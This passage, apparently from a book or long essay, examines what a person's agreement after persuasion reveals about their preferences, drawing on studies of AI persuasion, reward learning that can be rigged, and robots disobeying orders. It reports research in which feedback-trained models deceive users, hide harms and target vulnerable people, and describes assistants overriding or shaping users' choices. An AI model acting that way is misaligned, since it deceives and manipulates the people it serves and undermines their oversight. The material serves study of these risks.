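| Good advice from the man planning to lie | It should | Yes | Yes |
| The egoist novel | Probably | Probably | Probably |
| The brainwashing of Beth | Probably | Probably | Probably |

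Disclosure works best against influence that depends on concealment. The philosopher Alan Strudler holds that an influence is manipulative if it succeeds "only because the person is unaware" of how it works. If Ms Jackson's doctor admitted that he had chosen his wording to make her refuse, she would probably ask for the treatment again. The father already knows about the nagging, so disclosing it changes nothing for him. Disclosure can also lead people to discard good views. If the friend read about the plot, she might angrily reject two months of sound advice.

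The result of disclosure also depends on which values the person uses to judge what they learn. Beth might be grateful to her brainwashers, which was the problem with Christman's test. Asking how she would have reacted before they changed her gives a better answer, but it assumes that her earlier values have authority. By the same rule, the man who despises foreigners could veto his year abroad.

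A good counterargument can expose a one-sided selection of facts. It would have helped the patient whose surgeon boasted of his hospital's results without mentioning that they came from people with a different injury. Jacques needed someone to argue that life can be worth living without God. But the test fails if the person can no longer be moved by the other side's reasons. The novel's convert could follow every step of the case for altruism and still not be persuaded, because it appeals to a concern she has lost.

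It is also unclear whether the best counterargument is the most persuasive one or the soundest. Using the most persuasive may only set one manipulator against another. Using the soundest requires someone to decide which considerations should count, and in an argument about values that means taking a view of what the person ought to care about. It would help a little if people wrote down their reasons before a conversation that might change their minds and reread them afterwards.

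A delay gives fear, flattery and fatigue time to wear off. Michael Cholbi has observed that people whose resistance to temptation has worn down may form intentions that don't reflect their considered values, and a night's sleep might be enough to restore that resistance. But some unfounded changes of mind last. In experiments where a tablet altered people's answers to political questions, part of the effect remained a week later.

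A good change of mind can also fade. By Friday, Denny may want the piano again because he has stopped picturing the children. He may have recovered from a sentimental moment or lost sight of something important, and we can't tell which by waiting. Anyone who trusts his Friday view because it is calmer is assuming that calm preferences have more authority.

A change that fails one of these tests is worth examining, but a change that passes all three may still have come from brainwashing. Yudkowsky's appeal to conditions the person would endorse suggests another safeguard: asking people in advance what kinds of influence they would accept. The altruist might welcome any fact about the world but refuse a book that deadens its readers' sympathy, or a speaker who could have persuaded her of the opposite just as easily. Her answer wouldn't depend on values the persuader had given her. But she can't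 foresee every method, and the man who despises foreigners could use the same safeguard to refuse all conversation with them.

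## What an AI learns about a person by persuading them

Colin asks an AI assistant to book him a week at the seaside. The assistant, which has access to years of his messages, argues that he would be happier walking in the mountains, and Colin agrees. The assistant might then infer that he really wanted the mountains because he accepted its argument. A bolder assistant might book the mountain trip without discussing it with him, because he would accept the argument if he heard it.

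Either inference can be correct. Fred would accept the news that the diamond is in box B, and he did want box B. But Beth also accepts the values her dean's brainwashers gave her. What Colin's agreement shows depends on how likely he was to agree even if he would have preferred the seaside on reflection.

### One argument or ten

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of new evidence, makes this exact. Let *E* be the claim that Colin would endorse the mountains on reflection, and let *A* be the event that he accepts the argument. In terms of odds, the rule is

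P(*E* | *A*) / P(not *E* | *A*) = P(*E*) / P(not *E*) × P(*A* | *E*) / P(*A* | not *E*)

The left side is the odds on *E* after Colin has agreed. The first fraction on the right is the odds before he agreed. The second, the likelihood ratio, is how likely he is to accept the argument if he would endorse the mountains, divided by how likely he is to accept it if he wouldn't. His agreement supports *E* only if this ratio is greater than 1. If he is equally likely to agree either way, the odds don't change.

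Suppose, with made-up numbers, that the assistant starts by giving *E* a probability of 30%, which is odds of 3 to 7. Suppose also that people accept arguments of this kind 80% of the time when they would endorse the conclusion on reflection, and 20% of the time when they wouldn't. The likelihood ratio is 4, so if the person accepts the argument, the odds rise to 12 to 7, a probability of 63%. The assistant has learned something, but the chance that it is booking the wrong holiday is still more than one in three.

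Now suppose the assistant can try up to ten arguments, stopping as soon as one works, and Colin responds to each independently. If Colin would not endorse the mountains, his chance of resisting all ten is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%, so he accepts one about 89% of the time.

| Arguments the assistant may try | Colin accepts one, if he would endorse the mountains | Colin accepts one, if he wouldn't | Probability of *E* after he accepts |
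|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 20% | 63% |
| 2 | 96% | 36% | 53% |
| 3 | 99% | 49% | 47% |
| 5 | Nearly 100% | 67% | 39% |
| 10 | Nearly 100% | 89% | 32% |

With ten attempts allowed, Colin's agreement moves the probability from 30% to only 32%.

The last column is right for someone who knows only that Colin eventually agreed. His refusals are evidence too, and with these numbers each one divides the odds by 4. If he rejects the first argument and accepts the second, the two responses cancel out and the probability returns to 30%. If he rejects nine and accepts the tenth, the probability falls below one in 100,000. That last figure isn't credible, because real arguments overlap and the first nine may have been bad. But an assistant that records only the final yes discards most of the evidence he gave it.

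An assistant that only predicts Colin's reactions has no refusals to record. It can test thousands of arguments in private until it finds one it predicts he would accept. If the assistant is clever enough, it will find such an argument for going to the mountains, going to the seaside or spending the week at the office. Rosa, who had to decide whether to sell her farm, would accept the argument for selling if she heard only that one, and the argument for keeping the farm if she heard only that one. The fact that she would accept an argument therefore can't show which outcome she prefers.

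### Convincing anyone of anything

In *Hacking humans*, Armstrong (2017) gives a condition under which acceptance should not count as evidence. He argues that if an AI can convince any human of any belief in a given setting, such as a ten-minute text chat or one where the AI may state only facts, then the setting constrains the AI too little and the process is "unlikely to be truth-tracking". In the formula, both acceptance rates are then close to 100% and the likelihood ratio is close to 1.

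Scott Alexander's blog post *Epistemic Learned Helplessness* describes the same situation from the listener's side. If he knows that false arguments about a subject sound as convincing to him as true ones, then finding one convincing is no evidence for its conclusion. He would respond to a brilliant new theory of the Early Bronze Age by nodding, saying that it made complete sense, and refusing to change his mind. An assistant that took his nod for a change of mind would be wrong about what he believes, even before it considered what he really wants.

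Suppose the assistant could talk Colin into any holiday but doesn't abuse this power, and argues only for holidays it has good grounds to think he would endorse. He will probably enjoy the trip. But those grounds come from the messages the assistant read beforehand. His agreement is no further evidence that he would endorse the holiday, because he would have agreed to any other.

Armstrong says his condition is sufficient for distrust but not necessary. An AI might be able to sell anyone any holiday and yet be unable to talk anyone out of their religion. Such an AI would not meet the condition, but its success in selling holidays would still be worthless as evidence.

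Carlsmith discusses a similar test, on which influence is suspect if it would have worked whatever its content. He points out that some ordinary attachments fail this test, because people who grow up in a different town or family usually come to love that one instead. He also notes that some harmful influence passes the test because it depends on its content. The novel that turns its readers into egoists passes because it couldn't turn them into monks, but an altruist may still have good reason not to read it.

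The second, more basic limit is that if people's values come into existence partly through reflection, there may be no fact about what they value before they reflect. The usual complaint about a speaker who can convince people of anything, that he succeeds whether or not he is right, assumes there is such a fact for him to be right about.

### Finding a preference or creating one

The calculation about Colin assumed that *E* was already true or false when the assistant first spoke. That is plainly correct for Fred and the diamond, but not for Rosa, whose decision depends on which argument she hears first. An assistant that speaks to her before anyone else can determine her decision by choosing which argument to make first. If it begins with her promise to her father, she will decide to keep the farm and stand by that decision after hearing everything else.

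The assistant could then truthfully say that she had heard every argument and still endorsed its conclusion, but it would be wrong to add that she had wanted this all along. If she had heard the arguments in a random order, she would probably have sold. The assistant did nothing obviously wrong, since some argument had to come first, but it helped create her preference and should not claim to have merely discovered it.

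Armstrong distinguishes an AI that gets someone to perform a particular action from one that changes which outcomes they value. The two are hard to tell apart from what a person says. If Colin says "All right, book the mountains," the AI may have changed what he values or only got him to agree to the trip. He may also have always liked mountains and forgotten.

One way to separate these cases is to vary what the AI argues for. If Colin already had a settled preference for the mountains, a good case for the mountains should persuade him more easily than a good case for the seaside. Researchers can't try both on him from the same starting point, but they can take many similar people and choose at random which side the AI argues to each. If people mostly end up agreeing with whichever side they heard, their agreement shows little about what they wanted before the conversation. Researchers have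 run experiments of this kind on conspiracy theories and political issues, but rarely on holiday choices.

### Arguing either side

In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) asked 3,996 Americans to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and to rate their belief in it from 0 to 100. Each participant then discussed the theory with an AI that was randomly assigned to argue for or against it. The table shows how far belief moved in four experiments, the last of which used several models.

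| AI model | Average rise when the AI argued for the theory | Average fall when it argued against |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with its safeguards removed | 13.6 points | 12.1 points |
| Standard GPT-4o | 11.9 | 12.9 |
| GPT-4o with an instruction to be accurate | 4.6 | 11.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 23.2 | 17.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 16.1 | 25.3 |
| Grok 4 | 20.9 | 18.5 |

An automated fact-check of the theories in the first three experiments rated 91% of them false. In most rows of the table, an observer who knew only how far people moved could hardly have told whether the AI was arguing for a truth or a falsehood. Very large changes were more informative. In the first experiment, 16% of those who heard the case against their theory moved at least 40 points, compared with 7% of those who heard the case for it.

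The instruction to be accurate made the AI about two-thirds less effective at promoting the theories but barely less effective at debunking them. Promotion weakened partly because the AI failed to argue for the theory in 15% of the conversations where it was supposed to, and often argued against it instead. Even when it did argue for the theory, it had only 64% of the standard model's effect. A fourth model in the last experiment, GPT-5.2, behaved like this without that instruction. When the researchers told it to promote a theory, it usually argued against it, and belief fell by 14 points.

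So developers can build a persuader whose success depends partly on the truth. But accuracy alone doesn't guarantee this. In the quarter of conversations with the most accurate claims, arguing for a theory still raised belief by 5 to 12 points, depending on the experiment. The AI picked suggestive facts and left out their context, much as the surgeon did when he boasted about his hospital's results.

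Participants' impressions of the AI were also an unreliable guide. In the first experiment, those who heard the case for their theory rated the arguments stronger and more informative than did those who heard the case against it. But in the conversations across all four experiments where the AI argued as instructed, those who heard the case against their theory gave slightly higher ratings.

Costello and colleagues also found that people who trusted AI more were more persuaded by it, whichever side it argued, while frequent users of AI were less persuaded. If Colin trusts AI, his agreement is weaker evidence that he would endorse the mountains, because it could more easily have persuaded him to choose the seaside too.

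After the first experiment, the researchers told the misled participants what the AI had done, and a second AI conversation corrected the false claims. Belief fell by 19 points, to about 6 points below where it had started. This is good news about disclosure, but the correction also came from a persuasive AI, and both times people moved towards the side they had just heard.

In the last experiment, participants also wrote a social media post about their theory before and after the conversation, and said how likely they were to share it. Arguing against a theory cut the share of people who would post in its favour by 24 percentage points. Arguing for a theory raised that share by at most 9 points, even with the models that had raised belief by 16 points or more. Many people who told the researchers they now found a theory more plausible were apparently not ready to say so in public. They may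 have been protecting their reputations, or their new belief may have been too weak to act on.

### More claims, not better ones

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) examines what makes an AI persuasive. In the study, 76,977 British participants discussed 707 political issues with 19 models. Telling a model to supply facts and evidence worked best, shifting opinion by 10.6 points on a 100-point scale, compared with 8.3 when the model was simply told to be as persuasive as possible. But it also made the most persuasive models less accurate. In fact-checks, 62% of one GPT-4o version's claims were rated accurate under this instruction, compared with 78% under the others. The falsehoods don't seem to have helped, since telling a model to invent evidence made it no more persuasive. They look more like a by-product of making so many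 claims.

One of their training methods resembles the ten-argument example. The researchers trained a second model to predict how far each reply would shift a person's opinion. At every turn the AI drafted at least 12 replies, and the person saw only the one predicted to shift their opinion most. For openly available models, this increased persuasion by 2.3 points and lowered the share of accurate claims by 2.2 points. The person had no chance to refuse the other drafts, so the search that led to their agreement produced no record of refusals.

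Personal information made surprisingly little difference. The researchers gave some models a participant's initial opinion and the reasons for it, and sometimes also details such as age and political party. On average this added less than half a point. If the AI had been changing minds by working out what each person cared about, the information should have helped more. It may have been too limited to be useful, and an assistant with years of Colin's messages has far more to go on. Still, if an argument works about as well on strangers as on Colin, persuading him with it reveals little about him.

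In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), the AI competed against skilled people who could win cash prizes. Participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal before and after a text conversation that usually lasted about 15 minutes.

| Persuader | Average shift in agreement |
|---|---|
| Ordinary members of the public | 4.7 points |
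| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| The best tenth of entrants in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite competitive debaters | 8.3 |
| The same debaters after practising against the AI | 9.7 |
| AI | About 13 to 14 |

Of the participants who initially opposed the proposal, 48% supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24% to 34% for the groups of human persuaders. The AI's advantage came from its speed. When the researchers made it write short messages at the pace of a human typist, its checkable claims per conversation dropped from about 37 to 12, and it did no better than the coached debaters.

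The total number of claims a persuader made predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did. The share of claims that were false had almost no relation to whether participants felt that the persuader had lied. Extra claims can therefore make people more likely to accept a conclusion, whether or not they would endorse it on reflection.

In a further experiment, participants talked to the AI or to a canvasser from a firm that had raised funds for Save the Children for years, and could then give the charity any part of a £1 bonus. Those who talked to the AI gave about 15 pence more on average. Giving money away is better evidence of a preference than ticking a box, even if the amount is small.

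When the researchers contacted people again, most of the change had disappeared. Five to ten months after the political conversations, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 to a barely measurable 0.4. About four and a half months after the charity conversations, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new decision about donating. In the 2025 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues had found that 36% to 42% of the effect remained after one month.

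An AI that recorded people's answers at the end of the chat as their real views would have recorded a change that mostly disappeared within a year. This fading makes it hard to believe that most of them had wanted all along what they said they wanted after the chat. It doesn't prove that their original views were the considered ones, because they may have forgotten good arguments, as the tenant forgot her mould.

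### Listening without arguing back

People may also resist an AI less than they would resist another person. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes experiments by Tomaino and Jung on matters of opinion, such as whether to exercise in the morning or the evening. An AI wrote all the replies and argued against each participant's initial position, but some participants believed they were talking to a person. Those who knew it was an AI objected less, used fewer words like "but" and "however", and changed their minds more.

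Tomaino attributes this to a belief that an AI can't be persuaded. Many participants thought the AI had no real opinions, or that its makers had fixed its opinions in advance, so arguing with it seemed pointless. Arguing strengthens people's attachment to their own view because it makes them think of reasons for it. When the researchers told participants that the AI could change its mind, or gave them the goal of persuading it, they argued more and the AI's advantage shrank.

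An assistant that treats silence as consent will therefore overestimate how much its users agree with it. If Colin had discussed the holiday with his sister, he might have told her that he hates packing boots, and remembered how much he liked last year's beach. With the assistant he may just say "fair enough" and leave out the objection, which would have been the most useful thing for it to hear.

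The effect doesn't appear in every setting. Dolan (2025), in *AI conversations can reduce belief in conspiracies*, reports on a study in which an AI reduced belief in conspiracy theories by similar amounts whether people thought it was a machine or a human. Perhaps people defend their habits to another person more readily than they defend a doubtful theory, but nobody seems to have tested this explanation.

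A study of lifestyle choices points to another gap between persuading a person and learning about them. UBC Science's *Can AI persuade you to go vegan—or harm yourself?* (2025) reports that GPT-4 wrote eight sentences for every two from a human persuader and agreed with people more often, but that the human persuaders were better at asking questions to learn about the other person. GPT-4 also gave practical help, such as recommending vegan brands. That kind of help is easier to defend as a discovery, because a woman who already wanted to give up meat and only needed to know what to buy is in much the same position as Fred.

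### Eight weeks of quiet persuasion

All of these experiments deliberately put people into a persuasive conversation. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested persuasion during everyday chatbot use. They built a chatbot that 3,160 registered voters in three American states used as an ordinary assistant for four weeks. For the next eight weeks, some continued with the ordinary version. Others unknowingly used one instructed to argue against their opinion of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject fitted naturally into a conversation. A third group used the ordinary version and then had a single, openly persuasive conversation about basic income.

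Eight weeks of covert argument shifted attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations (a measure of how widely people's attitudes differ). The single open conversation shifted them by 0.36, about ten times as much. If participants had been voting on a monthly payment of $1,500, the covert argument would have moved about 1% of the votes and the open conversation about 21%.

The covert version had few opportunities to bring up basic income. It did so in only 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of its users never encountered the subject, even though the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to the platform for the last few weeks. But this doesn't explain the whole gap. Even among people who received at least one of the arguments because they had the covert version, the estimated effect was only 0.068 standard deviations. A passing remark in a chat about household bills is much weaker than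 a long conversation full of facts. Users of the covert version were also more likely than others to think the chatbot was biased and trying to persuade them, and less willing to keep using it.

Velez and colleagues conclude that one-off experiments probably overstate the danger that AI persuasion poses to democracy. They add that a determined company might persuade people more effectively than they did, because their instructions were deliberately restrained, they did not train the model to be more persuasive, and participants knew they were in a study.

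An assistant that helps people choose is in a position more like the single open conversation than the eight weeks of covert persuasion. When Colin asks for help with a holiday, the assistant is already discussing the subject it might persuade him about, whereas basic income seldom comes up while someone is planning dinner. He has also asked for advice, so the assistant doesn't need to hide its argument or wait for an opening. Participants in the open conversation could easily tell that the AI was trying to persuade them, but it still shifted their attitudes far more than the covert version did.

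### From political attitudes to preferences

Someone who turns against basic income after hearing that it would raise prices may still care about the same things, as the patient with the injured knee did after the surgeon corrected her odds. An AI that persuades people by supplying dozens of claims probably mainly changes their beliefs, not what they care about. Its success rate doesn't show whether it moves them closer to what they would want with full information, since accurate and inaccurate claims seem to persuade about equally well.

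Tastes could be harder to change than opinions about policy. Colin can compare the AI's claims with how he felt during his weeks at the seaside, but few participants had any experience of a basic income. Costello and colleagues also chose theories that people were unsure about, and Velez and colleagues chose an issue on which they expected opinions to be weakly held. Their results are therefore most relevant to choices where a person has little experience or no firm view, such as a first holiday in the mountains, and people tend to ask for advice about those choices.

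In *Language models are persuasive*, Stafford doubts that a change in people's ratings after a conversation lasts or leads to action. The donations are some evidence that it leads to action, but the follow-ups mostly support his doubt that it lasts. He adds that people whom an AI persuades one way will probably also meet someone arguing the other way. That is true in an election campaign, where each side has advocates, but if Colin consults only one assistant about his holiday, he may not hear the case for the seaside.

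None of these experiments measured what participants would have endorsed on reflection, so they can't supply real figures for the 80% and 20% in the example. A researcher could get closer with an experiment on personal choices. An AI would argue for a randomly chosen option and record whether each person accepted it. Everyone would then hear the best case for the alternative, learn how the AI had selected its arguments, and wait a month before deciding. The researcher could then calculate separate acceptance rates for people who finally chose the option and people who didn't. The final choice would be only a rough substitute for a considered preference, and the first conversation might have shaped it. To estimate that influence, the researcher would need another group who went through the same month without the AI's opening argument.

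## How an AI that learns preferences can also change them

Colin's assistant treated his agreement as stronger evidence than it was, but it had no stake in which holiday he chose. Many AI systems do have something like a stake, because their designers train them to score well. Suppose the designers score the assistant on how well each trip satisfies the preferences it has inferred, and mountain huts are easier to book than seaside hotels. The assistant will then score higher if it infers that Colin wants the mountains, and what it says to him partly determines what it infers.

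AI researchers often represent what a person wants as a reward function, a rule that scores outcomes. A preference learner is an AI system that infers such a rule from a person's words, choices or ratings, and acts on it. Its actions can't change the rule if it finishes learning before it starts to act, but if it learns and acts at the same time, they can affect both the outcome and the rule that scores it.

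### Asking the right parent

Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020), in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, illustrate the problem with a child who must find out which career to value. The child will ask one parent and adopt whichever career that parent recommends. Banking pays 10 to someone who values banking, while medicine pays only 1 to someone who values medicine. The child already knows that the mother will say banking and the father will say medicine. The expected score of asking a particular parent is

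Score(*a*) = Σ P(*h* | *a*) × P(*R* | *h*) × *R*(*h*)

Here *a* is the choice of parent, *h* is what happens as a result, and *R* is the reward function the child ends up with. The sum runs over every possible *h* and *R*. Asking the mother scores 10 and asking the father scores 1, so the child asks the mother. The child, who stands for the AI, has picked the reward function that is easier to satisfy without learning anything about careers.

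The child's behaviour becomes plainly wasteful if asking the mother lowers the score by 1 point, whichever career the child ends up valuing. By the banking reward function, asking the father would then score 10 and asking the mother 9. By the medical one, asking the father would score 1 and asking the mother 0. Asking the father is better by both, but the child still asks the mother, because that leads to valuing banking and scoring 9, while asking the father leads to valuing medicine and scoring 1.

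Armstrong and colleagues call a learning process riggable if the AI's behaviour can change the average reward function it expects to learn. The process is unriggable if that average is the same whatever the AI does. It is uninfluenceable if the reward function depends only on facts about the world, which the AI can discover but not alter. The child's learning can be any of these, depending on what the child believes about the parents.

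| What the child believes | What choosing a parent does | Type of learning |
|---|---|---|
| The mother will say banking and the father medicine | Decides the career | Riggable |
| Each parent is equally likely to say either, independently of the other | Leaves the chance of banking at one half, but decides the career if the parents disagree | Unriggable but influenceable |
| The parents agree, but the child doesn't know on what | Reveals their shared answer | Uninfluenceable |

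An AI can manipulate even an unriggable learning process. Suppose a coin toss decides which colour a chess program plays, and the program earns a point if it wins. Before the toss, it can flip a switch that makes it earn the point for losing instead. The chance that it will be rewarded for a white victory is one half either way, so the process is unriggable. But losing on purpose is much easier than winning, so the program flips the switch.

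A preference learner can also influence what evidence it gets by not asking. Armstrong and colleagues simulated the child as a program on a small grid, with money in one square, a stethoscope in another, and a penalty of 0.1 for each step. Until it asked a parent, the program scored itself by the average of the two reward functions. When both parents would have said medicine, the program avoided them and went straight for the money. It scored this trip at 4.9, which is half of 10, minus 0.1 for the step. The trip scored −0.1 under the reward function both parents would have given it. An assistant trained this way might never ask Colin whether he likes hills, because it could predict that his answer would lower its score.

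### What they would have said

Armstrong and colleagues propose a counterfactual remedy, which they explain with an envelope. If someone tells an AI to maximize whatever reward function will be in the envelope in an hour, it can write its own. If they tell it to maximize the one that would have been there had nobody turned it on, writing its own message gains it nothing. More generally, the designers choose a default way of behaving, and the AI aims at whatever it would have learned by behaving that way:

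P(*R* | *world*) = Σ P(*h* | *default*, *world*) × P(*R* | *h*)

The AI's actual behaviour doesn't appear in this formula, so no question it asks or avoids can change the reward function. This makes any learning process uninfluenceable, but the AI must be able to estimate what would have happened under the default. The designers must also define exactly what "asking" and "parent" mean, and settle much else in advance. Armstrong and colleagues warn that a process people can modify while the AI is running will almost certainly be riggable, which is a problem because people will want to correct an AI that has misunderstood them.

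The choice of default determines which reward function counts as correct. In the simulation, the default was to walk to the mother, so the correct reward function was by definition the one she would give. When the parents disagreed, the program with the remedy became a banker, just like the program that rigged its learning. It skipped the walk, but nothing in the method shows that the mother was the right person to ask.

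Silence is a natural default for an assistant, but a silent assistant that takes requests at face value would give Fred box A. A better default would be to tell him the relevant facts first. For Rosa and her farm, the designers would also have to choose which arguments she hears and in what order.

### Bob and the conspiracy theories

The counterfactual remedy is to find a reward function that the AI can't affect. In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) consider people whose reward functions change, partly because of the AI. In their model, each action can alter the world and the person's "cognitive state", which includes preferences, beliefs and emotions. The same event can then score differently depending on which version of the person judges it.

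In one example, an AI can show Bob conspiracy content or leave him alone. Bob doesn't want to see it, even if he would come to like it. Seeing it would turn him into a conspiracy theorist who always wants more. The original Bob scores each showing at −100, and the converted Bob scores it at 100. Suppose leaving the original Bob alone scores 0.

If each step is scored by Bob's preferences at the time, the first showing lowers the AI's total by 100, the second brings it back to zero, and the third puts it 100 ahead. An AI that plans at least three steps ahead will therefore convert him. Carroll and colleagues say that recommender systems trained on clicks implicitly use this kind of scoring, because each click reflects the user's preferences at that moment.

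Scoring every step by Bob's initial preferences protects him if he starts out uninterested in conspiracies. But if he is already a conspiracy theorist when the AI learns his preferences, it will keep showing him conspiracy content and, if he loses interest, try to draw him back in. Learning his preferences again later may not help, because he may still say he wants more.

An AI that acts on a person's initial preferences can also change that person. In a case adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, though he does nothing about it. An AI that judges every outcome by this ambition will push him into poetry and keep him there, even though he hates it once he is a poet.

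### Eight ways to keep score

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives that designers might give an AI.

| Objective | Preferences that score the AI's behaviour | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Those the person has at each step | It converts Bob |
| Final reward | Those the person ends up with | It converts Bob even if it plans only one step ahead |
| Initial reward | Those the person starts with | It locks in Bob's conspiracy theories and makes Derek an unhappy poet |
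| Natural shifts reward | Those the person would have had at each step without the AI | It still pushes Derek into poetry, and gives up on helping people develop better preferences |
| Constrained real-time reward | Those the person has at each step, provided they develop as they would have without the AI | It may allow little except doing nothing |
| Myopic reward | Present ones, looking only one step ahead | It offers clickbait and can't plan |
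| Privileged reward | One set that somebody has judged correct | Somebody has to choose the set, and pursuing it may still change the person for the worse |
| ParetoUD | Every set the person could come to have | It may allow nothing except doing nothing |

These failures all arise because the AI can affect the preferences used to score it, so changing them may be the easiest way to score well. Fixing the preferences in advance removes that incentive, but someone must then decide which preferences to fix, and pursuing them may still change the person, as it does Derek. The remaining option is to restrict the AI's influence on the person, which rules out much of what makes a teacher or therapist useful.

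Planning only one step ahead would protect Bob, since the first showing loses 100 points, but it wouldn't prevent influence that is rewarded immediately. Clickbait, for example, gets a click right away but makes users trust the recommendations less afterwards, and only an AI that plans further ahead would take that loss of trust into account.

ParetoUD, Carroll and colleagues' own proposal, lets the AI act only if every version of the person that could come about would consider the result at least as good as inaction. Among the policies that pass, it picks one that can't be improved for any version without making it worse for another. The original Bob objects to any conspiracy content, so the AI leaves him alone. This is sensible for Bob, but the rule also gives mistaken versions of a person a veto. If the Fred who thinks the diamond is in box A rates outcomes by which box is chosen rather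 than by whether he gets the diamond, he could veto box B.

Carroll and colleagues also point out that the influence can seem desirable when the same numbers come with a different story. If the AI offers piano lessons to a boy who hates them but would come to love playing, his scores could be exactly the same as Bob's. Many people would still want the AI to persist with the boy and leave Bob alone, but identical scores can't justify treating them differently.

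### When to disobey an order

An AI could avoid choosing among these objectives by just doing what people tell it to do. Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017), in *Should Robots be Obedient?*, calculate what that would cost. In their model, a person knows what she wants but sometimes gives the wrong order. The better an action is for her, the more likely she is to order it:

P(order *a*) ∝ exp(value of *a* / β)

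If β is close to zero, she nearly always orders the best action, and if it is very large, her orders are close to random. Suppose β is 2 and each evening she chooses between two dishes, one worth 2 to her and the other worth 0, though which dish is better varies. She will order the better dish 73% of the time, so a robot that brings whatever she orders gives her an average value of 1.46. A robot that has learned her tastes can give her 2 by bringing the better dish every time, but it has to disobey 27% of her orders to do so.

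Milli and colleagues prove that a robot that acts on its best estimate of a person's preferences does at least as well for her, on average, as one that always obeys, provided its model of her is right. The two do equally well only if she never makes mistakes. In their simulations, the robot mostly obeyed at first, then obeyed less as it learned, until it followed only the orders it would have chosen itself. The more mistakes a person makes, the more she eventually gains, but the gain takes longer because the robot also learns less about her preferences from her orders.

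The result changes if the robot's model leaves out something she cares about. She might order the duller dish because her guest is allergic to the other one. A robot whose model includes only flavour will treat the order as a mistake and bring the wrong dish. In the simulations, robots whose models left out relevant features disobeyed too often and could do worse than a blindly obedient robot. Robots whose models included irrelevant extra features were more obedient and still did better than a blindly obedient one. Milli and colleagues therefore recommend erring towards including too many features.

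They also suggest a way for the robot to notice that it is missing a feature. It obeys the first ten orders and, for each, checks whether any weighting of the features it knows about would make that order the best choice. If too many orders fail this check, it keeps obeying. This helped when features were missing and did no harm when they weren't. But the robot can't detect a missing feature whose effects look like an ordinary taste. If the guest comes every evening and is allergic to anything spicy, the robot may conclude that the woman likes bland food.

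The main objection to letting robots overrule orders is that a confident robot stops deferring. In this model, an order is only evidence about preferences, and once the robot has plenty of evidence, one more order hardly changes its estimate, even if it is an order to stop. A robot with a bad model can become just as confident as one with a good model, and the proof that disobedience can benefit the person assumes that the model is right. The woman may also care about making her own decisions, which is easy to leave out of a list of features. Milli and colleagues conclude that robots should eventually decide for themselves when to obey, but that for now they should err on the side of obedience.

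Obedience offers less protection when the AI can influence the orders. Milli and colleagues' robot can't change the woman's tastes or talk her into a dish. But an assistant could persuade Colin to ask for the mountains and then book the trip, and it would still have obeyed him perfectly.

### Ratings now and regret later

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested whether training an AI on users' ratings leads it to influence those users. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, they repeatedly trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small language model of the time, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. Within a few rounds, the model learned harmful behaviour, such as telling users that a failed flight booking had succeeded, because users who heard about the error tended to give bad ratings.

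One setting closely resembles Bob's. Users asked whether they should try something harmful, such as smoking, and those who tried it had a good experience and rated the rest of the conversation more highly. The model learned to leave out the drawbacks so that more users would try it. Williams and colleagues accept that this setting is unrealistic, since harmful choices don't usually turn out so well, but some users might enjoy their first few cigarettes.

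In another setting, the model acted as a therapist, and only 2% of users rewarded it for encouraging harmful impulses. It learned to recognize these users from their background details and encouraged only them, while giving everyone else suitable advice. Standard tests for flattery and toxic language showed no change.

Adding safety examples to the training data did little to fix the problem, even when they made up three-quarters of the data. Using another model to filter out harmful conversations worked better, but in the booking setting the trained model learned to talk users out of the trip instead of lying about the booking. When Williams and colleagues had the therapist model write out its reasoning, it almost always justified harmful advice as good for the user. So an AI's claim to be serving someone's real interests may come from the same training that taught it to do harm.

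No real people took part, and language models supplied the ratings, so the experiments can't show how common such behaviour is in practice. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) studied real use in *Who's in Charge?*. They used an AI system to classify 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude from one week in December 2025, looking for ones that could distort a user's beliefs, or in which the user handed over moral judgements or personal decisions to the AI. Severe cases of each kind made up fewer than one conversation in a thousand. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had at least moderate potential for one of these problems. More than 95% of the classifier's ratings were within one level of a human's, but this is a lenient test on a scale with only four levels.

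Sharma and colleagues examined conversations that users chose to rate. Those with moderate or severe potential for distortion received a thumbs-up more often than the average conversation. A model trained to predict which answers people prefer sometimes scored the more disempowering answer higher, although its makers had trained it to reward helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. Users' short-term approval may therefore be a poor guide to their longer-term interests. Sharma and colleagues also consider another explanation, that people have a robust desire to defer.

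Some users sent partners, former partners or relatives messages that the AI had drafted, then came back with regrets, writing things like "it wasn't me" and "I should have listened to my own intuition". Sharma and colleagues found signs that users had acted against their own values in 18 of every 100,000 conversations and had adopted a distorted belief in 48 of every 100,000. Most users in the second group expressed continued belief rather than regret. Some had ended relationships or lost money because of conspiracy theories that the AI had confirmed.

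The ratings and the regrets come from different sets of conversations, so the study doesn't show the same people approving at first and regretting it later. It also detects regret only if the user expresses it in the same conversation, and someone whose relationship has just ended may have no reason to do that. An AI company that adjusted its ratings to account for regret would still miss users who went on believing what the AI had told them.

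### Judging how preferences form

If neither ratings nor regret can be trusted, one alternative is to judge how the AI changed the person. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, argue that influence is unavoidable and that designers should govern it instead of trying to eliminate it. Their AI would still try to improve the person's well-being, but within five constraints:

- **Inner coherence:** the AI must not create too much conflict between a person's immediate wants, goals, identity and values.
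- **Reflective endorsement:** looking back at the end, the person must not be too dissatisfied with what happened.
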